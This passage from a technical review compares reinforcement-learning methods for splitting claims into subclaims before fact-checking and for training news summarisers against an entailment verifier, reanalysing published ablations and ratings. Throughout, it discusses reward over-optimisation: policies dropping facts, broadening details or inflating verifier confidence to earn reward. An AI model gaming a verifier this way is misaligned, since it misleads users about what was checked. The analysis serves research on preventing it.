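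The gate may even encourage the splitter to omit facts. A splitter that can no longer merge three facts can pass by writing three subclaims, or by writing one and dropping the other two facts. If the sentence is true, the second option can earn full marks and gives the judge and the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake. The splitter does not seem to have done this on a large scale, since the full recipe averaged 3.87 subclaims on four-fact PerplexityAI items, up from 3.15 before training. However, repeated facts would also raise this average, so it does not prove that the subclaims covered every fact.

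Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) did reward coverage in *DecomposeRL*. Their policy checks a claim by writing questions and answering them from a document, and it earns the coverage reward if a judge can reach the correct verdict from the answers alone. Removing this reward lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.1 points in-domain but by 3.9 points on two out-of-domain benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run, and the reward would not penalise leaving out a fact that has no effect on the verdict. Even so, the results suggest that in-domain tests can miss the damage from poor coverage. Tran and colleagues use a check that takes less compute, requiring every name, date and number that their software finds in the sentence to appear in at least one subclaim.

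### What the remaining runs can separate

The following scores come from the paper's ablation, a set of runs that each leave out part of the recipe. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the simple mean of the two published F1 scores.

| Training | PerplexityAI F1 | PerplexityAI subclaims | FELM F1 | FELM subclaims | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 | 68.02 |
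| Dense verifier reward, no SFT | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 | 68.83 |
| SFT only | 71.55 | 2.28 | 66.39 | 5.01 | 68.97 |
| SFT, then verifier | 71.70 | 2.03 | 66.10 | 4.43 | 68.90 |
| SFT, then checklist | 69.90 | 2.28 | 67.50 | 4.97 | 68.70 |
| SFT, then verifier and checklist | 73.15 | 2.36 | 67.23 | 5.22 | 70.19 |

All the reinforcement learning runs also include the format reward. The full recipe has the best mean, 2.2 points above the untrained prompt. The other four trained versions, including the verifier-only run that the recipe was meant to improve on, have means within 0.3 points of one another. No trained version beats the untrained prompt's published score on FELM.

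Those FELM scores appear to be F1 for supported answers alone, so the verdict counts reconstructed in the previous section are a better guide. The full recipe and the untrained prompt each gave 107 correct verdicts out of 184. The full recipe would have a slightly higher true macro-F1, at 54.7 against 53.0, because it rejects more of the unsupported answers. SFT with the verifier gave 104 correct verdicts, and SFT with the checklist gave 106. For SFT alone, several sets of counts are possible, with totals from 102 to 104. Each total has a standard error of nearly seven answers, so the differences are too small to rank these recipes on FELM.

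The in-domain differences are small too. On PerplexityAI, the full recipe leads the dense verifier-only run by 0.44 points, or roughly one item in 300. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, criticises the common practice of calling the higher of two scores better without testing whether the gap could be noise. A paired test, which compares two systems item by item, would be the natural way to test this gap, but it needs the individual verdicts.

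The effect of the warm start is clearer in the subclaim counts. Without it, the dense verifier reward cut the number of subclaims by 26% on PerplexityAI and 33% on FELM. When training started from the SFT model, the same reward cut them by 11% and 12%. The warm start therefore seems to have reduced the drift by more than half.

How the checklist contributed is less clear. Adding only the checklist to SFT left the counts almost unchanged and lowered the PerplexityAI score by 1.65 points, while adding only the verifier raised the score by 0.15. If these effects added up, using both rewards would give about 70.05, but the actual score was 73.15. Perhaps the gate stopped the policy from merging subclaims to raise the verifier reward, so it had to improve their wording instead. Variation between single training runs could also explain the gap.

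Magomere and colleagues did not test the checklist reward without SFT, either alone or combined with the verifier reward, so we can't tell whether the checklist would have prevented coarse splitting by itself, or whether the recipe needs a warm start. Roy Dipta and colleagues did without a warm start, training a general instruction-following model with seven rewards and no KL penalty. It reached 69.8% balanced accuracy out-of-domain, compared with 68.5% for the best prompt on the same model. Their policy also gives the verdict itself, so the result may not carry over to a splitter that works with a separate verifier.

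The ablation also provides little evidence about imitation as a continuing constraint, because every run used SFT only as a starting point, with no imitation term in the loss during reinforcement learning.

### Results on six tests

The paper's main comparison covers six tests. Four use biographies from the same source as the training data, with two or four facts per item. The other two are FELM and BingChat, which is a set of 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot on varied topics.

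| Test | Items | Untrained prompt, F1 | Full recipe, F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, two facts | 300 | 67.46 | 73.15 | +5.69 |
| PerplexityAI, four facts | 149 | 68.23 | 70.59 | +2.36 |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 249 | 79.73 | 81.74 | +2.01 |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 115 | 71.04 | 78.55 | +7.51 |
| FELM | 184 | 68.57 | 67.23 | −1.34 |
| BingChat | 396 | 60.00 | 59.21 | −0.79 |
| Mean of six | | 69.17 | 71.75 | +2.58 |

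The full recipe averaged 71.75, the highest mean in the paper. The teacher averaged 71.07 with the same prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 71.30, so the trained splitter roughly matches much larger models at a lower running cost. VeriScore, the best of the older prompts, averaged 69.76.

The improvement over the untrained splitter comes entirely from the in-domain tests, where the mean rises from 71.6 to 76.0. The gain is probably real because all four scores rose, but the tests are not fully independent, since the four-fact items are made from pairs of two-fact items. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of model evaluation, advises against standard error bars based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so the standard errors for the smaller tests are only rough.

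On BingChat, as on FELM, the published F1 appears to cover supported answers only. The paper reports that the full recipe accepted 61.06% of supported answers and rejected 50.00% of unsupported ones. These rates fit counts of 127 out of 208 and 94 out of 188, which give an F1 of exactly 59.21 for supported answers. For the untrained prompt, the reported F1 and balanced accuracy fit 129 supported answers accepted and 95 unsupported ones rejected. Across FELM and BingChat, the untrained prompt was right on 331 of 580 answers and the full recipe on 328.

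The recipe appears to have improved the splitter's in-domain performance without noticeable harm elsewhere, a better outcome than one would expect from the verifier-only runs. It did not improve the splitter's performance on unfamiliar data.

### Replacing the verifier

If the splitter had only learned to exploit the quirks of MiniCheck, the verifier used in training, its advantage should shrink with another verifier. Magomere and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison between the full recipe and the untrained prompt with ClearCheck-8B.

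| Test | Untrained prompt, F1 | Full recipe, F1 | Untrained prompt, balanced accuracy | Full recipe, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, two facts | 66.50 | 67.00 | 69.50 | 72.50 |
| PerplexityAI, four facts | 59.80 | 70.80 | 59.70 | 71.70 |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 65.40 | 79.90 | 66.60 | 79.60 |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 57.50 | 63.30 | 69.70 | 65.90 |
| FELM | 61.75 | 62.50 | 53.84 | 56.95 |
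| BingChat | 24.90 | 18.70 | 53.17 | 51.54 |

The full recipe has a higher F1 than the untrained prompt on five of the six tests and higher balanced accuracy on four. Its mean F1 is 60.4, against 56.0. This 4.4-point lead is larger than the 2.6-point lead with MiniCheck, which is good evidence that the splitter learned more than just what scores well with one verifier. Most of the 4.4-point lead comes from two in-domain tests.

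The two verifiers have much in common, however, so a verifier with unrelated training data would be a harder test. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, made ClearCheck by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that became the splitter. They used 57,000 examples from ANLI, a dataset about whether one text supports another, and 25,200 synthetic examples that require combining several facts. MiniCheck starts from a different model, InternLM2.5-7B, but its training data also mix ANLI with synthetic examples, which came from Llama-3.1-405B. That model also generated synthetic data for ClearCheck and was the splitter's teacher.

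On BingChat, the full recipe's F1 fell to 18.70, below the untrained prompt's 24.90. The paper attributes the drop to long answers, which average more than 30 subclaims, and to ClearCheck's very confident scores. Confidence matters because the pipeline combines scores on this test by taking their harmonic mean. If one of 30 subclaims gets 0.2 and the others get 0.9, the mean is 0.81 and the pipeline accepts the answer. With scores of 0.01 and 0.99 instead, the mean is 0.23 and the pipeline rejects it.

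The reported scores are consistent with 23 correct acceptances out of 208 and 173 correct rejections out of 188 for the full recipe, and 32 and 171 for the untrained prompt. The pipeline rejected nearly everything with either splitter, so the failure comes mainly from pairing ClearCheck with this rule. Magomere and colleagues did not test the verifier-only splitters with ClearCheck. That test would show whether those splitters had overfitted to MiniCheck and whether the added objectives prevented it.

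### Human ratings of the splits

Three of the paper's co-authors rated splits of 25 model answers, 429 sentences in all, without being told which method had produced each split. The methods were the full recipe, the teacher with the same prompt, FActScore and VeriScore. For each subclaim, the raters marked whether it was verifiable, faithful to the source and clear on its own. For each sentence, they marked whether the subclaims were complete and free of repetition. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

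The full recipe scored well on all five qualities and beat the much larger teacher on most of them. It was about as complete as FActScore and VeriScore, which is some reassurance that it wasn't leaving out facts. FActScore achieved its completeness by repeating information, and scored close to zero for avoiding repetition.

All three raters agreed on 81% of completeness judgements and 93% of repetition judgements. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.5 for completeness and 0.9 for repetition, where 1 is perfect, so the completeness ratings are less reliable. Hiding the method's name may not have fully blinded the raters, because FActScore often produces easily recognised claims such as "July is a month".

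Verifiability and clarity overlap with what the checklist rewarded, so high ratings on them mainly show that people agree with the judge to some extent. Completeness and lack of repetition are more independent tests because no reward measured them directly. The co-authors did not rate the untrained splitter or any of the partial recipes, so their ratings cannot show how much of the quality came from the prompt, the teacher's examples or the checklist.

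## Two other claim splitters, and how finely claims should be split

Two other systems learn how to split claims without imitating example splits. DyDecomp, from Lu and colleagues, rewards only the verifier's confidence, and it over-optimised that reward on one of its two data sources. DecomposeRL, from Roy Dipta and colleagues, combines a reward for the right verdict with six others, and it slightly improved average out-of-domain accuracy. Experiments without any training suggest that the best level of detail depends on the verifier, the text and the evidence.

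### DyDecomp: rewarding confidence

Lu and colleagues measure how coarse a claim is by its *atomicity*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so higher atomicity means a coarser claim. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and one with sixteen has atomicity 4. They assign −1 to near-empty fragments such as "String exists", which came from a claim about a poetry collection called *The String*.

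DyDecomp leaves the model that writes the splits unchanged. It trains a separate policy of only 4.7 million parameters, which uses the current list of claims to decide whether to split the next one. If the policy chooses to split, Llama-3-70B divides that claim in two and both halves go into the queue. The process ends when the policy chooses no further splits.

The training method is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It resembles GRPO but compares each decision with a second network's estimate of future reward, not with a group average. The reward is the change in the verifier's confidence:

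confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

reward = average confidence in the new pieces − confidence in the old one

Suppose the verifier gives a claim a 0.60 probability of being true, so its confidence is 0.20. After the claim is split in two, the verifier gives the halves probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, so its confidences are 0.90 and 0.80. The reward is the average confidence on the halves minus the confidence on the original claim, which is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Calculating it needs no labels, which saves the cost of annotation, but the reward is the same whether the verifier's confident judgements are right or wrong.

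Lu and colleagues justify the reward by showing that confidence and accuracy correlate at 0.88 across datasets, verifiers and levels of atomicity. They measured this on claims that no policy had optimised for confidence, so the correlation may not hold after training. The objective also has an entropy bonus, an auxiliary term that rewards the policy for varying its decisions. Removing it lowered confidence on sixteen-fact claims from 0.446 to 0.356, but the comparison did not include accuracy.

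### Higher confidence, lower accuracy

The paper reports average gains over four older splitting prompts of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy gain applies only to two-fact and four-fact items from PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT items of the same sizes, confidence also rose, but DyDecomp's accuracy averaged about 0.11 below that of the older prompts. The four-fact results show the contrast most clearly:

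| What the verifier receives | ChatGPT, older prompts | ChatGPT, DyDecomp | PerplexityAI, older prompts | PerplexityAI, DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | 80.9–88.7% | 65.2% | 40.6–60.1% | 66.4% |
| Worked examples | 83.5% | 75.0% | 37.8–39.2% | 46.4% |
| The claim alone | 80.0–83.5% | 50.9% | 37.8–39.2% | 42.1% |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy over-optimised confidence on ChatGPT items, although they describe the result as a negligible gain in accuracy, not a loss. They blame the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex and less well-sourced claims.

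The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the pipeline may have rejected every four-fact item in some settings, so that its score was just the share of false items. This would explain why, with worked examples, all four older prompts scored exactly 83.5% on four-fact ChatGPT items and three of them scored 39.2% on four-fact PerplexityAI items. For two-fact items, the lowest scores with worked examples are near 61% for ChatGPT and 22% for PerplexityAI. If those are also shares of false items, merging independent pairs would make about 85% and 39% of four-fact items false, close to the scores in the table.

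DyDecomp may then have done little more than make the pipeline accept more items. That would raise accuracy on PerplexityAI, where most items are true, and lower it on ChatGPT, where most are false. On two-fact PerplexityAI items, DyDecomp's best score was 75.3%, slightly below the roughly 78% that accepting every item would score. On four-fact items, its best score was 66.4%, above the 61% for accepting every item, so DyDecomp may also have improved some verdicts. Balanced accuracy would distinguish better verdicts from a shift toward acceptance.

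### The 2026 re-test

Magomere and colleagues ran DyDecomp on their six tests, where it averaged 1.66 subclaims per input. On BingChat's long answers, the pipeline accepted 93.69% of supported answers but rejected only 8.02% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was 50.86%, barely better than guessing.

This failure is not visible in DyDecomp's published F1 of 67.60. That score is higher than the full recipe's 59.21, but both appear to be F1 scores for supported answers alone. DyDecomp's two recall figures are consistent with accepting 193 of 206 supported answers and rejecting 15 of 187 unsupported ones, and these counts reproduce 67.60 exactly. True macro-F1 would be about 41 for DyDecomp and 55 for the full recipe.

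In BingChat, a single refuted claim makes the entire answer unsupported. If the answer isn't split, that claim can be missed in both search and scoring. For an answer with 29 true statements and one false one, a search based on the full text will mostly find pages about the main topic. The verifier then gives the whole answer one score, using evidence that confirms nearly everything in it. Splitting gives the false statement its own search and score, although averaging the 30 scores can still hide it.

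However, coarse splits do not always lead to acceptance. MiniCheck rejected most FELM answers when given them whole. DyDecomp's Llama verifier seems to accept a long text when the evidence covers most of it, whereas MiniCheck tends to reject a long text unless the evidence covers all of it.

Magomere and colleagues, who ran the re-test, have a competing system. They kept DyDecomp's original verifier but used MiniCheck for their own splitter. They also gave DyDecomp entire answers, while every other system received single sentences. Keeping DyDecomp's original configuration is defensible, but the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the splitting policy.

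The subclaim counts also raise doubts about whether the re-test reproduced the original policy. DyDecomp averaged 1.62 subclaims for two-fact PerplexityAI items, 1.66 for four-fact ones and 1.72 for BingChat answers, so the number of subclaims barely changed with the length of the input. The original paper says that an effective policy for this verifier should split claims into single facts, and that DyDecomp excels at this. Such a policy would produce about four subclaims from a four-fact item.

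### DecomposeRL: seven rewards against shortcuts

DecomposeRL trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, with GRPO on 5,464 labelled claims. The trained model writes and answers questions about a supplied document instead of searching for evidence, and gives the verdict itself. The rewards cover format, the correct verdict, and the number and variety of questions. Further rewards for coverage, necessity and joint quality use the larger Qwen3-32B as a judge.

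The question-count reward discourages the policy from asking too little or too much. With n questions and a target of n*, it is

max(0, 1 − |n/n* − 1|)

Each claim has its own target, taken from the number of questions GPT-5 mini wrote for it. If the target is three, a set of three questions scores 1, a set of two or four scores 0.67, and a set of six or more scores 0.

A policy could still reach the target with questions that contribute nothing. Roy Dipta and colleagues first asked the judge how relevant each question was, but it gave about 0.9 to nearly all of them, including tangential ones. The necessity reward instead tests what happens when an answer is missing. The judge reaches a verdict from all the answers, then again with one left out:

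| Verdict from all answers | Verdict with one answer left out | Score for that question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | 0.5 (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

The set of questions receives the lowest of its individual scores, so several useful questions cannot compensate for a harmful one. As a side effect, when one answer exposes the error in a false claim, questions about the true parts become redundant, and the necessity reward alone would favour dropping them. The question-count reward works against this.

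Joint quality gives little reward to questions that look good in one respect but fail in another. The judge scores whether the document can answer the question, whether the question addresses a single point, and whether the policy's answer is faithful to the document. The reward multiplies these three scores for each question and averages the products. An answerable, single-point question with an invented answer might score 1, 1 and 0, which gives an average of 0.67 but a product of 0. If the policy replies that it does not know, the faithfulness score is left out, so the reply does not count as a wrong answer.

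### Accuracy with and without each reward

DecomposeRL reached 86.3% balanced accuracy on nine in-domain tests and 69.8% on two that the paper calls out-of-domain. Roy Dipta and colleagues then removed five of the rewards, one at a time:

| Version | In-domain | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Out-of-domain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
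| All seven rewards | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 69.8 |
| Without necessity | 86.2 | 53.9 | 76.1 | 65.0 |
| Without coverage | 86.2 | 57.1 | 74.6 | 65.9 |
| Without variety | 85.7 | 58.2 | 74.9 | 66.6 |
| Without joint quality | 85.6 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Without question count | 86.2 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 68.1 |

No removal lowered in-domain accuracy by more than 0.7 points, but out-of-domain losses ranged from 1.7 to 4.8 points. Every reduced version scored above the untrained prompt in-domain and below it out-of-domain. Magomere and colleagues described the same pattern in their verifier-only runs, but with much smaller and less varied test sets. These results suggest that in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to which auxiliary rewards are worth keeping.

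The ranking of the rewards is much less certain, since each row comes from one training run. All five comparisons use the same full run, so an unusually high score on that run would make every removal look harmful. In other runs with all the reward types, Roy Dipta and colleagues varied the share of claims that had labels. The out-of-domain mean was 69.7 with 10% labelled, 65.0 with 50% and 65.4 with 70%. This drop is as large as the biggest ablation effect. They attribute it to interference between the labelled and unlabelled rewards, but it could equally reflect variation between runs.

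The two out-of-domain tests also differ in how new their data are to DecomposeRL. The paper says neither contributed to training, but its table of training data lists 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact, about a fifth of the total. The authors removed near-duplicates of test claims, but similar material remained. On LLM-AggreFact, DecomposeRL did not improve on the untrained prompt, so its whole out-of-domain gain comes from CoverBench.

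Longer training did not cause over-optimisation in this case. The out-of-domain mean rose from 65.4 after one pass through the data to 69.8 after two, while in-domain accuracy barely changed. If the policy had been fitting the quirks of its judge, the out-of-domain mean would more likely have fallen. The experiments stopped at two passes, so they cannot show whether it would fall with further training.

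### Whether a splitter needs imitation

DecomposeRL learned to split claims without SFT or a KL penalty, but its starting model was already capable. SFT may matter more when the starting model cannot produce usable splits, because GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model samples.

DecomposeRL also took some guidance from a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, whose splits set the target number of questions and determined which claims were complex enough to include in training. The policy never copied the text of those splits, but the count reward trained it to match their level of detail. In Magomere and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's examples supplied both the wording and the level of detail.

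Removing the count reward lowered out-of-domain accuracy by only 1.7 points, the smallest drop of the five, so this borrowed target may not be essential. The ablation tables give accuracy but not question counts, so they don't show whether the policy started asking fewer questions or the other rewards kept the number steady. A direct test of imitation would be to train the same policy with and without an SFT warm start, keeping all seven rewards and repeating each run several times.

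DyDecomp did not use imitation either, but its frozen 70-billion-parameter splitter could already write subclaims. Its problem was that the reward did not distinguish correct confidence from misplaced confidence, and a warm start would not have changed that.

### Finer splits are not always better

FActScore, the prompt that produced entries such as "1942 is a year", averaged 22.92 subclaims and an F1 of 65.51 across the six tests of Magomere and colleagues. BingChat inflates the average count, with 72.56 subclaims per answer. The four biography tests give a cleaner comparison because the number of facts in each item is known. The following figures are simple means over those tests, whose items contain an average of three facts:

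| Splitter | Subclaims per item | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp (different verifier) | 1.6 | 64.8 |
| Untrained prompt | 2.7 | 71.6 |
| Full recipe | 3.2 | 76.0 |
| VeriScore prompt | 3.8 | 74.7 |
| FActScore prompt | 14.0 | 67.7 |

The splitters that stayed close to three subclaims did best. FActScore's low score may come partly from repetition and trivial statements rather than from fine splitting itself.

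Hu and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, e the chance that poor search results spoil a single check, and E the combined noise from splitting and from several searches. The expected accuracy is then

- A(whole text) · (1 − e) without splitting
- A(smaller parts) · (1 − E) with splitting

Suppose splitting raises the noise from 5% to 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 on the simpler claims still improves overall, from 0.57 to 0.64. A strong verifier whose accuracy rises only from 0.85 to 0.88 gets worse overall, from 0.81 to 0.75. Hu and colleagues did not measure the noise terms, so the formula explains their results only qualitatively.

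Their experiments broadly agree with it. The finest splits of single Wikipedia claims lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by nearly nine points but raised the score of AlignScore, a weaker verifier, from 54.8% to 56.9%. On FELM answers, GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with about five subclaims and 57.9% with nearly nine. With only 184 answers, the small gain is within sampling error, but the larger drop is less likely to be.

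In a more controlled test, Hu and colleagues made 3,000 longer texts, each by joining one to nine single-sentence claims from BingChat. They then had GPT-4o split each text into a specified number of subclaims.

| Claims in the text | F1, unsplit | Best F1 | Subclaims at best F1 | F1 with nine subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 (unsplit) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.79 |
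| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because longer texts are more likely to contain a refuted claim. For texts with several claims, some splitting helped, but the best number of subclaims was often smaller than the number of claims in the text.

The quality of the splits matters as well as their number. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check finished splits for omissions, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, then revise them. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, this raised FActScore's balanced accuracy on FELM from 57.9% to 67.0%, recovering the accuracy lost by splitting.

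Evidence can also limit what splitting achieves. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complex rumours from Twitter whose subclaims had human labels and hand-selected evidence. A Qwen model's macro-F1 rose from 56.4 on whole claims to 62.7 when it received both the labels and the matched evidence for each subclaim. It reached only 58.7, a gain that could be due to chance, when it received the labels but the same general evidence for every subclaim. The researchers conclude that splitting needs closely matched evidence. Matched evidence is not sufficient, though, because the score fell to 54.9 without the correct subclaim labels, which a real system has to predict itself.

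The right level of detail also varies with the text and the verifier. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact-checking, splits a consumer sentence listing three side effects into three claims, but keeps causal chains in clinical case descriptions whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that the smallest claims can lose the context needed to understand them, so neither extreme is ideal. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, one verifier was most confident on single facts and another on claims containing four. Setting a separate target for each claim, as DecomposeRL does, fits this evidence better than using one fixed level of detail, but GPT-5 mini chose DecomposeRL's targets without reference to any particular verifier.

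## Summaries rewarded by an entailment model

A summariser, like a claim splitter, can satisfy a verifier by giving less detail. Roit, Ferret and colleagues documented this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), three years before the claim-splitting experiments. Their verifier was an *entailment model*, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. Training against it made news summaries shorter and more often supported by the article. Human raters mostly found the shorter summaries better, so the loss of detail was not purely harmful.

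### A reward for supported summaries

The main dataset, XSum, contains about 200,000 BBC news articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as the reference summary, and the summariser is given only the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the articles support only about 20% of these reference summaries.

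They began with SFT on XSum, using T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and then applied reinforcement learning. The verifier was another T5-XXL, trained on ANLI, a dataset that also went into MiniCheck and ClearCheck. For an article x and a complete summary y, the reward is

(1 − α) · log P(entailed | x, y) + α · log[π_SFT(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The second term is the KL penalty, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. The reward does not use reference summaries.

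Because the reward is logarithmic, it rises most when the model improves summaries that the verifier rejects. Raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.50 adds 3.9 to the log-probability, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1.

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each summary's original probability by its entailment probability raised to the power (1 − α)/α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The power is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. If a doubtful detail lowers the entailment probability from 1 to 0.5, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the version without the detail, relative to the version with it, by 512 at α = 0.1 and by 16 at α = 0.2. If the detail leaves the entailment probability at 1, these odds would stay the same under the ideal policy.

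### Regularisation, temperature and length

Roit and colleagues compare two reinforcement learning runs with imitation baselines that use the same verifier. One baseline was trained only on the reference summaries that the verifier accepted, about 60% of the data. Another was trained on all the reference summaries, each labelled with whether the verifier had accepted it.

| Training | Entailed (%) | Q² | ROUGE-2 | Length |
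|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.93 | 41.08 | 22.77 | 21.69 |
| SFT, accepted summaries only | 74.54 | 43.01 | 21.36 | 20.74 |
| SFT, labelled summaries | 71.64 | 43.26 | 22.70 | 20.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger regularisation | 83.17 | 48.40 | 22.37 | 20.14 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker regularisation | 94.66 | 54.84 | 19.95 | 17.72 |

The entailment column gives scores from the verifier used in training. Q² is a separate consistency metric based on questions and answers, ROUGE-2 measures how much the two-word sequences in a summary overlap with those in the reference summary, and length counts words and punctuation marks.

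Weaker regularisation cut length by 18% and stronger regularisation by 7%. Imitating only accepted summaries also cut it by 4%, so summaries on XSum seem to get somewhat shorter as they become better supported, whatever the training method. For each percentage point of entailment gained, summaries lost about 0.09 words with this filtered imitation, 0.08 with stronger regularisation and 0.13 with weaker regularisation. The last gains in entailment therefore shortened summaries the most per point, but Q² also kept rising, which suggests that those gains were at least partly real.

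The fall in ROUGE-2 is harder to interpret. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) advised pairing entailment with a measure such as ROUGE, because entailment does not take the reference summary into account. On XSum, though, the references contain unsupported details, and removing such details from a model's summaries can lower their ROUGE score.

The two reinforcement learning runs differed in both α and sampling temperature. The weaker setting used α = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, and the stronger one used α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature concentrates sampling on the words to which the policy already assigns the highest probability.

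A separate ablation varied α and temperature independently. At a fixed temperature, a smaller α gave higher entailment, lower ROUGE and shorter summaries. At a fixed α, a higher temperature also raised entailment and lowered ROUGE, while a lower temperature kept summary lengths closer to the dataset average. Both changes probably contributed to the difference between 20.14 and 17.72, so the table overstates the effect of α alone. Roit and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature helps the policy explore summaries unlike the references.

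The SFT models generated summaries with *beam search*, which tracks several likely continuations at once, while the reinforcement learning models sampled theirs. This may explain some of the difference in length between the two groups' summaries.

### How rejected summaries became acceptable

To see what the policy had learned, Roit and colleagues followed its summaries of 200 articles through training under the stronger regularisation. They compared checkpoints 4,000 steps apart and selected 60 cases in which the verifier's verdict had changed, usually from rejection to acceptance. Some summaries had changed in more than one way:

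| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a time, place or cause | 27 |
| Changed the claim itself | 16 |
| Replaced a specific detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced a person or other participant | 8 |

One summary used broader wording, saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Another, about a boy's death at a water park, no longer said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". It also changed the boy's age from three to four, so the omission alone may not explain the new verdict on the summary.

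Between 27 and 40 of the 60 summaries became less specific, depending on how much the two categories overlap. The policy earns the same reward for removing a doubtful detail as for correcting it, and removing it does not require finding the right fact. Most changes were local and left the main event and its participants in place.

The sample cannot show how often the policy dropped details that the article supported. Removing a supported detail from a summary that the verifier already accepts leaves the verdict unchanged, so such cases would not appear among the 60. Comparing all the summaries before and after training, and checking each lost detail against the article, would show how much useful information disappeared. The run with weaker regularisation would be more informative to examine, because it shortened summaries about two and a half times as much.

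### The smallest model lost half its length

Roit and colleagues also trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, using the same settings. Entailment rose substantially at every size. The average summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest began to write summaries half as long as the references.

The paper offers two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy the verifier while still summarising well. Each policy's reference model was also the same size as the policy, and a larger reference model may assign a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty more effective against them. Training the smallest policy with a penalty toward the largest SFT model would help distinguish between these explanations.

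The smallest model did not collapse in the run reported in the main results. Because training at that size was unstable, this run used a temperature of 0.3, with α = 0.1. Its summaries averaged 17.72 words, compared with 20.52 after SFT, and entailment rose from 52.44% to 79.90%. The paper describes the collapsed run as using the stronger regularisation, which is supposed to include the same temperature, so it is unclear which setting prevented the collapse.

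### What human raters thought

Three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary of 100 XSum articles. Each entry below is the percentage of "yes" answers:

| Summaries | Fully supported | Captures the main idea (salience) | Only necessary details (conciseness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| SFT | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Stronger regularisation | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
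| Weaker regularisation | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The shortest summaries did best on all three questions, and raters found nearly all of them easy to understand. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. But even if each summary counted only once, the advantage of weaker regularisation over SFT would be more than twice its standard error on every question.

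From SFT to the weakly regularised policy, the verifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points and the raters' judgement of support rose by 29. The policy therefore does not seem to have mainly exploited its verifier's mistakes, which would have raised the acceptance rate much faster than the raters' judgement of support.

The verifier still missed many errors. By majority vote, raters found 39 of the 100 weakly regularised summaries unsupported. In 28 of these the problem was local, usually a name, number, place or job title that did not appear in the article, and the verifier had accepted most of these 28 summaries. Training against the verifier cannot remove errors that it doesn't detect.

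The raters also did not judge whether a summary left out useful secondary details. They judged salience by whether the summary captured a main idea, and conciseness by whether it avoided unnecessary details, so a summary could omit the suspected offence in the water park case and still pass on both. The ratings are good evidence that the shorter summaries kept the main point more often, but not that the details they dropped were unimportant.

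The effect of this training also depends on the starting model. The SFT model had learned from references that raters found unsupported and wordy, so there was plenty to remove. Similar training might do more harm to a summariser that already produced accurate, useful detail.

### From Reddit posts to news

Roit and colleagues also trained a model on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries by their authors, and tested it on CNN/DM, a news dataset, without further training.

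| Test data | Training on Reddit | Entailed (%) | Q² | ROUGE-2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | SFT | 94.11 | 74.34 | 14.87 | 27.69 |
| Reddit | Reinforcement learning | 99.39 | 77.55 | 14.81 | 26.57 |
| News | SFT | 92.53 | 69.52 | 11.85 | 30.14 |
| News | Reinforcement learning | 95.00 | 71.08 | 11.79 | 28.16 |

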